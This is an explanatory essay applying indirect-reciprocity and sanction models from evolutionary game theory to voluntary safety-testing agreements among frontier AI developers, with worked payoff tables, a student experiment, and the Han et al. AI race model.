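# Indirect reciprocity and sanctions in safety cooperation among AI developers

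## Why developers are tempted to skip agreed safety tests

Indirect reciprocity is the practice of helping or refusing to help others according to how they have treated third parties. Evolutionary biologists study it as one explanation of why people cooperate with partners they may never meet again. It could also help enforce safety-testing agreements among the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, called developers here. If a developer broke its promise to test its systems, its reputation would suffer and the others could stop sharing research with it.

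Agreed safety tests are those a group of developers has promised to run before training a system further or releasing it. A developer that skips them is a defector. Joint research is the work or access the developers share, such as evaluations, safety methods, incident reports or the use of each other's models.

Agreed testing is a collective action problem. All developers do better if everyone runs the tests than if nobody does, but each does better still by skipping them while the others run them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described AI development this way in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believed many AI companies would like to take less risk than competition allows.

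### What developers had promised by late 2026

Most of the promises are voluntary. In July 2023 seven US companies gave the White House commitments meant to make their products safe before release, according to AP's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). The main successor is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. Its signatories agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work. The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. In December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year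 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, have also signed a "Paris call" that commits them to permit some independent testing. When BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, Google and Meta had not signed the call, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

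### What a test costs the developer that runs it

Safety tests take staff, data and computing time, but the delay is probably a greater burden. Askell and colleagues list what a company can gain by being first: patents or trade secrets, customers who find switching inconvenient, and early access to scarce hardware and talent. A developer that stops to test risks losing some of these gains. They also acknowledge that being first may bring no advantage. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if that matters more than being first, developers have less reason to skip tests.

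Developers themselves talk as if being first matters. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that his company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and offset part of the loss, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes. Two months earlier, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Developers therefore face a collective action problem, because each gives up much less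 by being cautious if its rivals are cautious too.

The same delay is also evidence against a purely cynical reading, since Anthropic took it without waiting for its rivals. The account comes from Amodei, who has a stake in it, and the delay was for security and alignment work, which is related to agreed testing but not the same. Still, a company that cared only about speed would not have delayed. Askell and colleagues treat developers as profit-seekers only to analyse a worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can become self-fulfilling.

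Developers also have commercial reasons to test, because customers avoid unsafe products, injured parties sue and regulators step in. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay less for a risky one, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Developers therefore pay for tests that mostly benefit others.

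### Five developers and one promise

Suppose five developers have agreed to test. Each developer that tests loses 5 units, on an arbitrary scale, and gives the other four a total benefit of 10, or 2.5 each. The benefit might stand for safety findings the others can use, or for preventing an accident that would have brought distrust on the whole industry.

Suppose each of five developers can run a safety test that lowers its own payoff by 5 and raises each other developer's payoff by 2.5. If all five test, each gains 10 from the others and nets 5. If none test, they all get 0. A developer that skips the test while the other four run it gets 10, and one that tests alone loses 5.

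| Other developers that test | Payoff from testing | Payoff from skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |

Skipping is better by 5 in every row, so a developer's best choice in a single round doesn't depend on what its rivals do. But when one developer skips, it gains 5 and the other four lose 10 between them, so the total falls from 25 to 20. If all five reason this way and skip, the total falls to 0. Game theorists call this an n-person prisoner's dilemma.

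The example leaves out any gain a developer makes from its own tests. If testing saved a developer 6 by preventing lawsuits and keeping customers, it would test without any agreement or enforcement. So the example applies only to tests whose benefit goes mostly to others. It also counts only the five developers and leaves out the public, which has a stake in the tests too.

### Reciprocity and standing

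The table describes a single round, but developers deal with each other for years. Repeated dealings allow direct reciprocity, in which each party decides whether to help another based on how the other has treated it. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed this as an explanation of cooperation in 1971. In the standard two-party model, the giver loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*, and cooperation can last only if the probability *w* of another meeting exceeds *c*/*b*. The loss from a test is half the gain, so *w* would have to exceed one half. Developers that expect to stay in business would easily meet this condition.

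The rule is for pairs, but a test benefits all the developers. Suppose one of the five defects and a second retaliates by stopping its own tests. The defector's payoff drops from 10 to 7.5, but the payoff of the three that kept testing also drops, from 2.5 to 0, which gives them a grievance too. Because retaliation harms everyone, reciprocity tends to work badly in groups, though this is only one of the reasons. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, cite earlier modelling in which repeated play is unlikely to sustain cooperation in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are close kin. Five is below that number, so direct reciprocity might still work here, even though it can't target only the defector.

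A more targeted sanction requires something that developers can withhold from the defector alone. Joint research fits, because a developer can share an incident report with three rivals and leave out the fourth. Under indirect reciprocity, any developer may refuse to cooperate with the defector, not only the one that suffered most, because each has a standing, a good or bad reputation that determines whether others will cooperate with it. An assessment rule defines how observers turn conduct into standing. The choice of rule matters most when a developer refuses to cooperate with a defector, since the refusal can itself look like defection.

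For indirect reciprocity, the simple condition is *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation. If joint research also costs its giver half of what it is worth to the receiver, developers would need to know each other's record more than half the time. This condition is harder to meet than the one on *w*. Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, and a developer that has skipped a test has a strong incentive to hide it. There is also no common testing method, so two honest observers may disagree on whether a developer tested at all.

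### Two kinds of sanction, and who pays for them

Exclusion means withholding joint research from a defector. Costly punishment means taking a loss to impose one on the defector, for example by funding a lawsuit against it or selling below cost to take its customers. Both hurt the defector, but they have different effects on the finances of the developer that applies them.

Take punishment first. Let any developer pay 1 to fine a defector 3. One of the five has skipped its tests, and some of the remaining four punish it:

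| Developers that punish | Defector | Each punisher | Each tester that does not punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 2.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 1.5 | none |

A developer earns 5 by running the agreed safety tests. If it skips them, it still earns 7 after one fine but only 4 after two, so punishment deters skipping when two punishers are willing to fine it.

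The problem appears in the last two columns, where non-punishing testers end up 1 ahead of punishers whenever both are present. These second-order free riders do the agreed testing and benefit from any compliance the fines produce, but leave the punishing to others. If all four testers reason this way, nobody punishes, and the defector gets 10 again.

The obvious fix is to fine the non-punishers as well. But fining them reduces the punisher's own payoff, so a developer that punishes only defectors does better than one that also punishes non-punishers. Henrich and Boyd describe this as pushing the problem back to higher orders. They found three solutions in the existing literature and considered none satisfactory. Some scholars assume that a state or another outside institution does the punishing, which moves the burden elsewhere without explaining who accepted it. Others let the chain of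 punishers of non-punishers continue forever, which Henrich and Boyd compare to a mathematical trick. A third group assumes that punishing doesn't reduce the punisher's payoff at all. Henrich and Boyd object that any reduction, however small, brings the dilemma back.

### Evolutionary stability, and what it means for five companies

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can outperform it. In the running example, testing without any sanction is not stable, because a single developer that skips testing earns 10 while the testers around it earn 2.5. Universal skipping is stable, because a lone tester earns minus 5 while the developers around it earn 2.5 each.

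If every developer runs the agreed tests, is prepared to punish those that don't, and never makes a mistake, there is no one to fine. A developer that has stopped punishing then earns as much as the rest, so nothing drives it out. Once developers sometimes miss a test by mistake, punishers bear the cost of fining them, and the developer that doesn't punish earns more. Henrich and Boyd put the difference at roughly the group size times the error rate times the cost of punishing. For five developers, a 5% error rate and a cost of 1, the difference is 0.25 a round. This small gap is enough for them to conclude that punishment is "not evolutionarily stable" when copying whoever does best is the only process in the model.

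Their own solution adds a second force, a tendency to copy whatever most others do. Because the gap is so small, a weak tendency can close it. They measure its strength from 0 to 1, relative to the pull of success. The strength needed is about the error rate times the loss to the punisher, divided by the loss to the punished, which is a little under 0.02 with the numbers above. Sustaining testing by conformity without punishment would take more than 0.5. They think values that high are very unlikely, since no new practice could ever spread.

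This model may not fully apply to AI developers. It draws groups at random from a very large population whose members learn by imitation. In an industry of five companies, an alternative strategy can't be rare, because a single company that adopts it is already a fifth of the industry. Companies also plan, so they would consider how their own payoffs would change if they stopped punishing, rather than just copying whoever is ahead.

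A developer that plans ahead and one that imitates whoever is doing better can reach opposite decisions about punishing. Suppose exactly two of the five developers are known to be ready to punish, which is just enough to keep the others testing. If one of the two gave up punishing, it would save 1 whenever a fine fell due. But with one punisher left, skipping tests pays again, and as soon as another developer skips, the payoff to everyone who still tests drops from 5 to 2.5. A planner that foresees this loss keeps punishing. An imitator misses it because the remaining punisher's payoff also falls, leaving the developer that quit ahead by 2.5 to 1.5.

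Planning does not always solve this problem, however. With three known punishers, any one of them can safely stop punishing, and each would like to be the one that does. Henrich and Boyd say that rational-choice accounts of punishment face the same dilemma as evolutionary ones. The direction of the incentive in their model carries over to AI developers, but the prediction that punishers must dwindle away does not, because it depends on who copies whom.

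In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, developers copy what succeeds, at least where the success is visible and takes the form of engineers accepting jobs. Punishing a rival at a loss to oneself may not attract many recruits, so developers may be less likely to copy it.

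All of these difficulties arise because punishing another developer lowers the punisher's own payoff by 1. Excluding that developer from joint research could instead raise the punisher's payoff, because the punisher saves the resources it would have spent on providing the research. The mutual aid model builds on this saving.

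## The view that exclusion enforces itself

If a developer can save resources and keep its good name by refusing to help a defector, it has no reason to leave that to others, and the group doesn't need a court or fund to enforce its testing promise. The anthropologists Panchanathan and Boyd make the best argument for this view in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004). They linked a collective action problem to a system of mutual aid and showed that the threat of losing the aid can sustain the collective action.

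They were writing about human societies in general. No published model appears to apply their game to AI developers, so applying it to safety tests and joint research is an interpretation. The closest model is probably in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), which draws on indirect reciprocity, but its players are AI creators, users and the media. Work on AI races tends to leave reputation out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, lists reputational concerns among the features of real races that its simplified design lacks.

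### The two stages

Groups of *n* members play the game. In stage one, each member decides once whether to contribute to a collective action. Contributing costs the member *C* and gives the others a total benefit of *B*, shared equally. For developers, contributing means running the agreed safety tests. The five-developer example has this form, with *C* = 5 and *B* = 10, the same values Panchanathan and Boyd use in their main illustration.

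Stage two is the mutual aid game, which runs for many rounds. In each round, one randomly chosen member is needy, and every other member can give it help worth *b* at a cost of *c*, where *b* > *c*. After each round the game continues with probability *w*, so it lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. For developers, a round begins when one of them needs something the others could supply, such as details of an incident, an outside evaluation of its model or a safety method it hasn't developed.

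Panchanathan and Boyd start with three strategies:

| Strategy | Runs the agreed tests? | Shares research with |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | No | Nobody |
| Cooperator | Yes | Anyone in need |
| Shunner | Yes | Anyone in need and in good standing |

Everyone begins in good standing. A member that doesn't contribute in stage one loses its good standing permanently. A member that did contribute loses its good standing if it fails to help a needy member in good standing, but only until it helps someone in a later round. Refusing to help a member in bad standing doesn't affect the refuser's own standing. Without this rule, called justified refusal, a Shunner would lose its good standing by shunning others.

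The lifetime ban is a simplification, and Panchanathan and Boyd say their results don't depend on it. The results do require that skipping the collective action hurt a member's standing more than a single failure to help does. Otherwise a developer could skip a test that costs 5 and then restore its standing by sharing one report that costs 1.

They also assume that every member knows every other member's full history, and they call this essential. Developers that test in private don't meet this condition.

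### Why the refuser comes out ahead

Suppose receiving help adds 2 to a developer's payoff, and giving it subtracts 1 from the payoff of each developer that helps. One of the five developers has skipped its tests and now needs help understanding an incident. A Cooperator, which tests and helps everyone, loses 1 by helping. A Shunner refuses, loses nothing and stays in good standing, so it ends the encounter 1 ahead of the Cooperator. When developers punished by fining, the punisher ended each encounter 1 behind a tester that did not punish.

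The defector loses help worth 8, since four developers each withhold 2. The refusers save a total of 4, so the group is 4 worse off. Panchanathan and Boyd accept that exclusion makes the group worse off in this way, but no single member can avoid the loss by leaving others to do the refusing. They conclude that there is no second-order free-rider problem, which Fowler questions in *Human cooperation*.

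Eleventh-century Mediterranean traders seem to have used a similar rule. According to the historian Avner Greif, a coalition of them agreed never to hire an agent who had cheated a member. If such an agent later traded on his own account, other agents could cheat him without the coalition holding it against them. Like the standing rule in the mutual aid game, this protected the reputation of anyone who acted against a cheat.

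The argument works only if developers can withhold help from one party at a time. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) examines games in which members help as a group, and finds that every stable way of sustaining cooperation follows the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". If all five developers ran a single shared evaluation project, the four in good standing would have to stop the whole project to refuse the fifth, which would leave them worse off too.

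### How much joint research it takes

Refusing a defector may pay, but the threat of refusal also has to be large enough to make developers test. Panchanathan and Boyd show that a population of Shunners keeps out rare Defectors if

((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)) × (*b* − *c*)(1 − *we*) > *C*

Here *e* is the probability that a member accidentally fails to help when it means to. The left side is what a member of a Shunner group can expect to gain from mutual aid over the whole game, and a Defector gives up all of it. The right side is what a Defector saves by not contributing.

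The left side is based on a member's average payoff per round. In any round, a member has a 1 in *n* chance of being the needy one and receiving *b* from each of the other *n* − 1 members. Otherwise it is a helper and loses *c*. Its average payoff is therefore (*n* − 1)/*n* times (*b* − *c*). Dividing by 1 − *w* multiplies this by the expected number of rounds. The factor 1 − *e* removes the help that accidents prevent, and 1 − *we* removes the rounds in which the member is itself in bad standing because of an accident in the previous round.

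Panchanathan and Boyd's main illustration uses groups of 100, with *w* = 0.95, *e* = 0.05, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *C* = 5. The game then lasts 20 rounds on average, and the left side is 0.99 × 19 × 0.9525, or about 17.9. This is well above 5, so Defectors cannot invade.

With five developers, each has fewer partners, so (*n* − 1)/*n* drops from 0.99 to 0.8. If everything else is unchanged, the left side is about 14.5. After we add the payoffs from the testing stage, a developer that tests and shares gets 5 + 14.5 = 19.5, and one that skips the tests gets 10 and no joint research. The five-developer figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured what joint research is worth to a developer or what it costs to provide.

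The result depends heavily on how long developers expect the sharing to last:

| Expected rounds of joint research | Value of joint research to each of five developers | Enough to cover a test that costs 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | No |
| 6 | 4.4 | No |
| 7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 10 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 20 | 14.5 | Yes |

The threshold is about 6.9 rounds. If developers expect fewer than about seven more occasions on which one of them will need help, the threat of exclusion is too weak, and a developer does better by skipping the test. This threshold is sensitive to the other values. If the help were worth 1.5 to the receiver instead of 2, developers would need nearly fourteen rounds. If a test cost 15 instead of 5, twenty rounds would be slightly too few.

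The condition is also harder to meet in the industry than in the game, because members of the game contribute once and then help each other for many rounds, while developers must decide whether to test each new model. A developer that never tests saves 5 each time, so the group needs about seven rounds of joint research per model rather than seven in total. If each developer released two models a year, there would have to be about fourteen occasions a year when one of the five needed the others' help. Members of the game are also equally able to give help and equally likely to need it, which poorly describes companies of unequal strength.

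### Why mistakes help

Henrich and Boyd found that occasional mistakes undermine costly punishment, because punishers lose some of their own payoff each time they punish one. In the mutual aid game, mistakes have the opposite effect.

If a developer means to share an evaluation with another but fails to, perhaps because its staff are dealing with an emergency, it falls into bad standing. If it then needs help in the next round, a Cooperator helps it and loses 1, while a Shunner refuses and loses nothing. Neither loses standing, so the Shunner is ahead. Panchanathan and Boyd find that Shunners resist invasion by Cooperators whenever *wec* is greater than zero, which means that the aid has to continue, mistakes have to happen now and then, and helping has to reduce the helper's payoff. With five developers and the values above, a Shunner would end up roughly 0.7 ahead over twenty rounds.

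If nobody ever made a mistake, no one in a group of Shunners and Cooperators would be in bad standing. The two strategies would behave identically and earn the same, so nothing would stop Cooperators from becoming common. That would be dangerous, since Cooperators help anyone, including a developer that skips its tests. Occasional mistakes keep shunning from disappearing, because they put some developers in bad standing and give Shunners a reason to refuse help.

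This argument is clever, but it depends on developers behaving oddly. In the model, everybody knows when a failure to help was an accident, and Shunners still refuse to help the partner who failed. Real companies would probably forgive a plainly innocent lapse, which would make them more like Cooperators. The saving of 0.7 is small enough that a little goodwill, or the wish to keep a useful partner, could outweigh it.

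Panchanathan and Boyd's result also covers only accidents that everyone sees the same way. They did not analyse perception errors, in which members disagree about who cooperated, because the mathematics became intractable.

### What exclusion can hold in place

The condition for keeping out Defectors doesn't contain *B*, the benefit that contributions bring to the group, because Defectors and Shunners benefit equally from other members' contributions. Panchanathan and Boyd therefore conclude that exclusion can sustain any behaviour, even one that leaves everyone worse off, as long as members lose less by it than they gain from mutual aid.

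Suppose the five developers had agreed on a test that still costs each of them 5 but is now so outdated that each developer's testing gives the other four a total of only 2. Each developer loses 3 when everyone runs the test, but one that stopped would save 5 and lose joint research worth 14.5, so all five would continue. This is a realistic worry because AI develops so fast that a test can become uninformative within a few model generations. The benefit *B* also counts only the members' gains. A promise to keep quiet about accidents might benefit all five developers and harm the public, and exclusion could enforce it just as effectively as it enforces testing.

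Exclusion therefore adds force to whatever the developers have agreed, and someone still has to make sure that they agreed on something worthwhile.

The model also does not guarantee that developers will cooperate. Universal defection remains evolutionarily stable, because a lone Shunner has nobody to share research with. Panchanathan and Boyd find that a population with too few Shunners moves towards universal defection, while one with enough moves to a stable state in which members contribute and exclude non-contributors.

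In a group of five developers with twenty expected rounds, each partner in joint research is worth about 3.6 to a developer. A test costs 5, so it takes two partners to cover it. If two developers already test and share only with those that test, a third gains by joining them, and the coalition of three could sustain itself even if the other two never test.

Shunners spread more easily if members of the same type tend to meet. Panchanathan and Boyd call this tendency assortment and measure it by *r*, which is zero when groups form at random and higher when members of the same type group together. When everyone else defects, rare Shunners need only a little assortment to spread, and they need less the longer mutual aid lasts. Two Shunners who meet gain from a long partnership and lose nothing by refusing to help Defectors, who would never have helped them.

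### When developers already share research

Defectors in the model both skip the tests and refuse to help, but a real developer might skip its tests and still be a generous research partner. Panchanathan and Boyd include a fourth strategy, the Reciprocator, that behaves this way. Reciprocators don't contribute to the collective action, but they help anyone in good standing. They judge standing only by whether a member helps others, not by whether that member contributes.

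Panchanathan and Boyd think a population of Reciprocators is the more likely starting point, because mutual aid probably evolves before anyone ties it to a collective action. They show that rare Shunners cannot invade such a population when groups form at random.

The two types come into conflict because they use different assessment rules. Shunners see that the Reciprocators didn't contribute, and put them in bad standing for life. When a Reciprocator needs help, the Shunners refuse. The Reciprocators recognise no offence that would justify this, so they treat the refusal as an ordinary failure to help and put the Shunners in bad standing too. Both types are following their own rules correctly, but their disagreement drives what Panchanathan and Boyd call "a moral wedge" into the community.

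A few Shunners among many Reciprocators come off much worse from this split. For large groups without errors, Panchanathan and Boyd find that rare Shunners increase only if

*r* × [*B* + (2*bw* − *c*)/(1 − *w*)] > *C* + (*wb* − *c*)/(1 − *w*)

The left side is what Shunners gain from meeting other Shunners. The right side is what they lose by contributing plus the help that Reciprocators no longer give them. With the values used so far, the right side is 5 + 18, or 23, so Shunners lose more than three times as much from the missing help as from contributing. When groups form at random, *r* is zero, so the left side is also zero and Shunners die out.

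More rounds of mutual aid don't solve the problem, because they also increase what a Shunner gives up. In one set of examples where contributing costs only 1, rare Shunners can displace Reciprocators when mutual aid lasts many rounds, but only if assortment is very high, at around *r* = 0.5. With few rounds, an *r* of 0.25 is enough, but Shunners can then no longer keep out Defectors, so shunning needs different conditions to start than to last.

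The same calculation for five developers shows how much a developer would risk by going first. In the table below, every developer that doesn't both test and shun is a Reciprocator, sharing continues for twenty rounds on average, and nobody makes mistakes. The table leaves out the benefit from other developers' tests, which a developer receives whichever strategy it chooses.

| Other developers that already test and shun | Payoff from joining them | Payoff from sharing regardless of tests |
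|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 5.6 |

The first developer to switch would lose 19. A second would still lose by following, but the third and each later one would gain by joining. Shunners do better than one might expect in the last row because helping another Shunner restores their reputation among the Reciprocators until they next refuse to help one. Three developers could switch together, but each would then have 16.5 (11.5 plus 5 from the other two's tests), barely more than the 16 it had before. They would gain substantially only after the last two developers joined.

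OpenAI and Anthropic took a step towards joint research in 2025 by carrying out a joint evaluation exercise. Lawfare notes that the exercise focused on models that were already public, and suggests the companies may have feared that using unreleased models would bring more scrutiny from regulators. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that developers should work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom.

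If Panchanathan and Boyd are right, it would be much easier for developers to make testing a condition of joint research from the beginning than to add it later. Developers that do joint research for years without asking who has tested become Reciprocators. If one of them later refused a partner over skipped tests, the others would think it had stopped cooperating for no good reason, and they might stop sharing with it. Developers may still be early enough to avoid this, because a few exchanges between two companies are not yet a settled practice.

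OpenAI's charter already contains a promise of this general kind. Askell and colleagues record that OpenAI pledged in 2018 to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Like a Shunner's help, the offer depends on how the other project behaves towards safety. But it applies to one unusual situation near the end of a race, and the charter's wording leaves OpenAI to decide who qualifies. Developers can't tell from the promise what they would lose next month by skipping a test.

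The same trap can also stop a group from improving its rules. Panchanathan and Boyd found similar results when a few members of a population of Shunners try to replace one collective action with another, such as forest clearing with forest preservation. The reformers and the rest each see the other as failing to contribute, and the reformers lose out because they are few. A developer that replaced the outdated test in the earlier example with a better one would face the same problem, unless the group could change its tests together.

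### Ways out of the starting problem

Panchanathan and Boyd list several processes that could overcome the starting problem and take a population from Reciprocators to Shunners, including chance fluctuations, individual calculation, competition between groups and the spread of ideas from more successful groups. All of these favour Shunners as long as the collective action benefits the group and mutual aid is worth more than what members give up to contribute. Calculation seems the most relevant to companies. Five developers can meet, see that they would all gain by linking joint research to testing, and announce the change on the same day. Competition between groups probably matters less, since there are very few groups of frontier developers.

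Other researchers have looked for mechanisms that work without much initial cooperation. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* points out that models of indirect reciprocity usually assume a fairly harmonious population from the start. It describes work by Bhui and colleagues in which people choose whom to exploit by reputation. If people prefer to exploit those known to be selfish, and exploitation hurts enough, everyone has a reason to cooperate to avoid becoming targets. The equivalent among developers might be to recruit engineers from a company known for skipping tests before recruiting from any other. This would need no joint research, but it would work only if rivals held back from recruiting at careful companies, and they have no obvious reason to do so.

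Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, modelled a more direct form of exclusion, in which members shut free riders out of the benefits of the collective action. They found that this can overcome both of the usual difficulties with punishment, which are that punishers can't spread when they are rare and are displaced by non-punishers when they are common. Exclusion works even if it lowers the excluder's own payoff and sometimes fails, and it needs neither reputation nor repeated dealings.

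Sasaki and Uchida's result is stronger than Panchanathan and Boyd's, but it applies only to benefits that members can withhold. Developers can withhold the findings of a safety test from a rival that ran none, but that rival still benefits when the tests prevent an accident. Sasaki and Uchida's model therefore fits better when more of the value of testing comes from shared findings.

### The experiment with students

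Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck tested the basic idea on people in an experiment published in 2002, before Panchanathan and Boyd published their model. *Human Cooperative Behavior* (Semmann, 2003) gives the full account. The experiment involved 114 first-year students in 19 groups of six, a group size close to the number of developers in the running example. Each student began with 20 Deutschmarks (about 10 euros) and played 20 rounds under a pseudonym.

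The students played two kinds of round. In a public goods round, each student could pay 2.50 marks into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among all six. A student who paid got back only 0.83 marks of the payment, a net loss of 1.67. In an indirect reciprocity round, each student could give up 2.50 marks so that another student received 4. Before a student decided, a screen displayed the possible receiver's record in both kinds of round. The pairings ruled out direct repayment, since no student could give to someone who could have given to them.

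Ten of the groups alternated between the two kinds of round for the first 16 rounds. The other nine played eight public goods rounds in a row and then eight indirect reciprocity rounds. In these nine groups, contributions to the pool fell sharply over the public goods rounds, as they usually do in such experiments. Contributions did not fall significantly in the alternating groups, and the students in them contributed considerably more on average and earned more from the pool.

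The students' refusals followed the pattern the theory requires. In the alternating groups, a student who had just failed to pay into the pool was significantly more likely to receive no help in the next round. In the groups that played in blocks, the students who had contributed least in the first eight rounds tended to be refused help more often when the indirect reciprocity rounds began.

All 19 groups finished with four public goods rounds, and the experimenters told about half of them that no more indirect reciprocity rounds would follow. Contributions fell in those groups and held up in the others. This is good evidence that the prospect of needing help later, and not just habit, kept the students contributing. It also agrees with the seven-round calculation in one respect, since the threat of exclusion stopped sustaining contributions once the students knew they had no later help to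 lose.

Milinski and his colleagues stress that a student who refused to help needed no special motive to punish, because refusing saved money. But the sums don't fit Panchanathan and Boyd's condition very well. A student who dropped out of both games would have saved 1.67 marks in each public goods round and lost a net 1.50 in each indirect reciprocity round. Free riding therefore paid slightly better, even if the others always refused to help. The students contributed anyway, perhaps because they cared more about the 4 marks they stood to lose than the 2.50 they would save, or because they disliked having a bad reputation. The experiment is better evidence that people protect their reputations than that they make the calculation in the model, which companies may be more likely to make than first-year students.

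Another doubt is that the students may have refused free riders out of personal grievance, since everyone in a group lost money when one member didn't pay. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a later experiment in which Semmann and colleagues addressed this. They had 12 students play at once and mixed the groups, so that in the indirect reciprocity game students met people who had built their reputations in a different public goods group. Semmann reports that it made no difference where a reputation came from. If the same is true of companies, a research partner that was never party to the testing agreement might also refuse a defector.

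In another, less encouraging experiment, Semmann found that students cut their contributions as soon as they knew that a decision wouldn't affect their reputation, and raised them again when it would. Developers that test in private often know that their decisions won't affect their reputation.

The experiments give some hope for the starting problem. The students refused on their own initiative to help those who hadn't paid into the pool, so the practice didn't have to spread from a single person. But the alternating groups had played only one round of indirect reciprocity when the pool first opened. They had no long-standing habit of helping each other regardless of contributions, so nobody had to break with old partners to start refusing.

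## The view that developers must pay to punish each other

In the mutual aid game, a developer that refuses to help a defector saves the cost of helping. By contrast, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lists refusing to share and collaborate as one way to slow down an unsafe rival, and its model assumes that a developer that slows a rival also slows itself. On this view, exclusion is costly punishment, and each developer would rather leave it to the others.

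The better assumption depends on the kind of joint research. A developer that writes up an incident for a rival in trouble gets nothing directly in return, so refusing saves it effort. If two developers test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, the one that stops also loses the other's tests of its own models.

### The race

The basic model is older. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, describe two developers racing to dominate some area of AI. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which means following safety precautions, or UNSAFE, which means ignoring them. Under a testing agreement, SAFE would mean running the agreed tests. The letters *b* and *c* have new meanings here:

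| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Speed of an UNSAFE developer (a SAFE one moves at speed 1) | 1.5 |
| *c* | Cost of the precautions, per round | 1 |
| *b* | Benefit from the AI market each round, which the developers divide in proportion to speed | 4 |
| *B* | Prize for finishing first, which they split if they tie | 10,000 |
| *W* | Rounds a SAFE developer needs to finish | 100 or 1,000,000 |
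| *p* | Probability that a developer that is always UNSAFE has a disaster and loses everything | Varies |
| *d* | Probability that others detect an UNSAFE developer in a given round | 0 unless stated |

A developer that is UNSAFE half the time runs half the risk of disaster. Before disaster and the prize come in, each round pays a developer as follows:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
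|---|---|---|
| Plays SAFE | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Plays UNSAFE | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

If both developers are SAFE, they split the market benefit of 4 equally and each pays 1 for precautions. If only one is SAFE, its faster rival takes 2.4 of the 4. The SAFE developer gets the other 1.6 and pays 1 for precautions, leaving it with 0.6. If neither is SAFE, each gets 2.

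UNSAFE is better by 1.4 whatever the rival does. In the earlier example, all five developers lost out when everyone skipped the tests. Here, the two developers earn more in a round when both are UNSAFE than when both are SAFE, so precautions are worth having only because of the disaster.

Detection makes UNSAFE less attractive. When others find out that a developer was UNSAFE, they stop using its products for that round, so it earns nothing and a SAFE rival gets the whole market. An UNSAFE developer facing a SAFE one therefore expects (1 − *d*)*sb*/(*s* + 1), and the SAFE one expects −*c* + (1 − *d*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *db*. Two UNSAFE developers each expect (1 − *d*²)*b*/2. When *d* is 0.5, a developer facing a SAFE rival expects 1.2 a round from being UNSAFE, only slightly more than the 1 it would get from being SAFE too. This advantage disappears once *d* passes about 0.58.

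The prize changes the picture again. Take a race of 100 rounds, no detection and a 60% risk of disaster. Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round:

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always UNSAFE | 61 | 30.8 |

Two SAFE developers finish together and split the prize, so each gets 50 a round from the prize and 1 from the market. An UNSAFE developer facing a SAFE one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize. It would get 150 a round from the prize and 2.4 from the market, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping any of this, so its expected payoff is 61. Two UNSAFE developers finish equally fast and expect 30.8 each, which is less than two SAFE developers get, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

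### How much risk makes a dilemma

At other levels of risk there may be no dilemma. When the prize is much larger than the market benefit, Han and colleagues show that two SAFE developers do better than two UNSAFE ones if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

When *s* is 1.5, the threshold is 0.33. UNSAFE developers get the prize 1.5 times as fast, which makes up for the risk as long as they have at least a two-thirds chance of keeping it.

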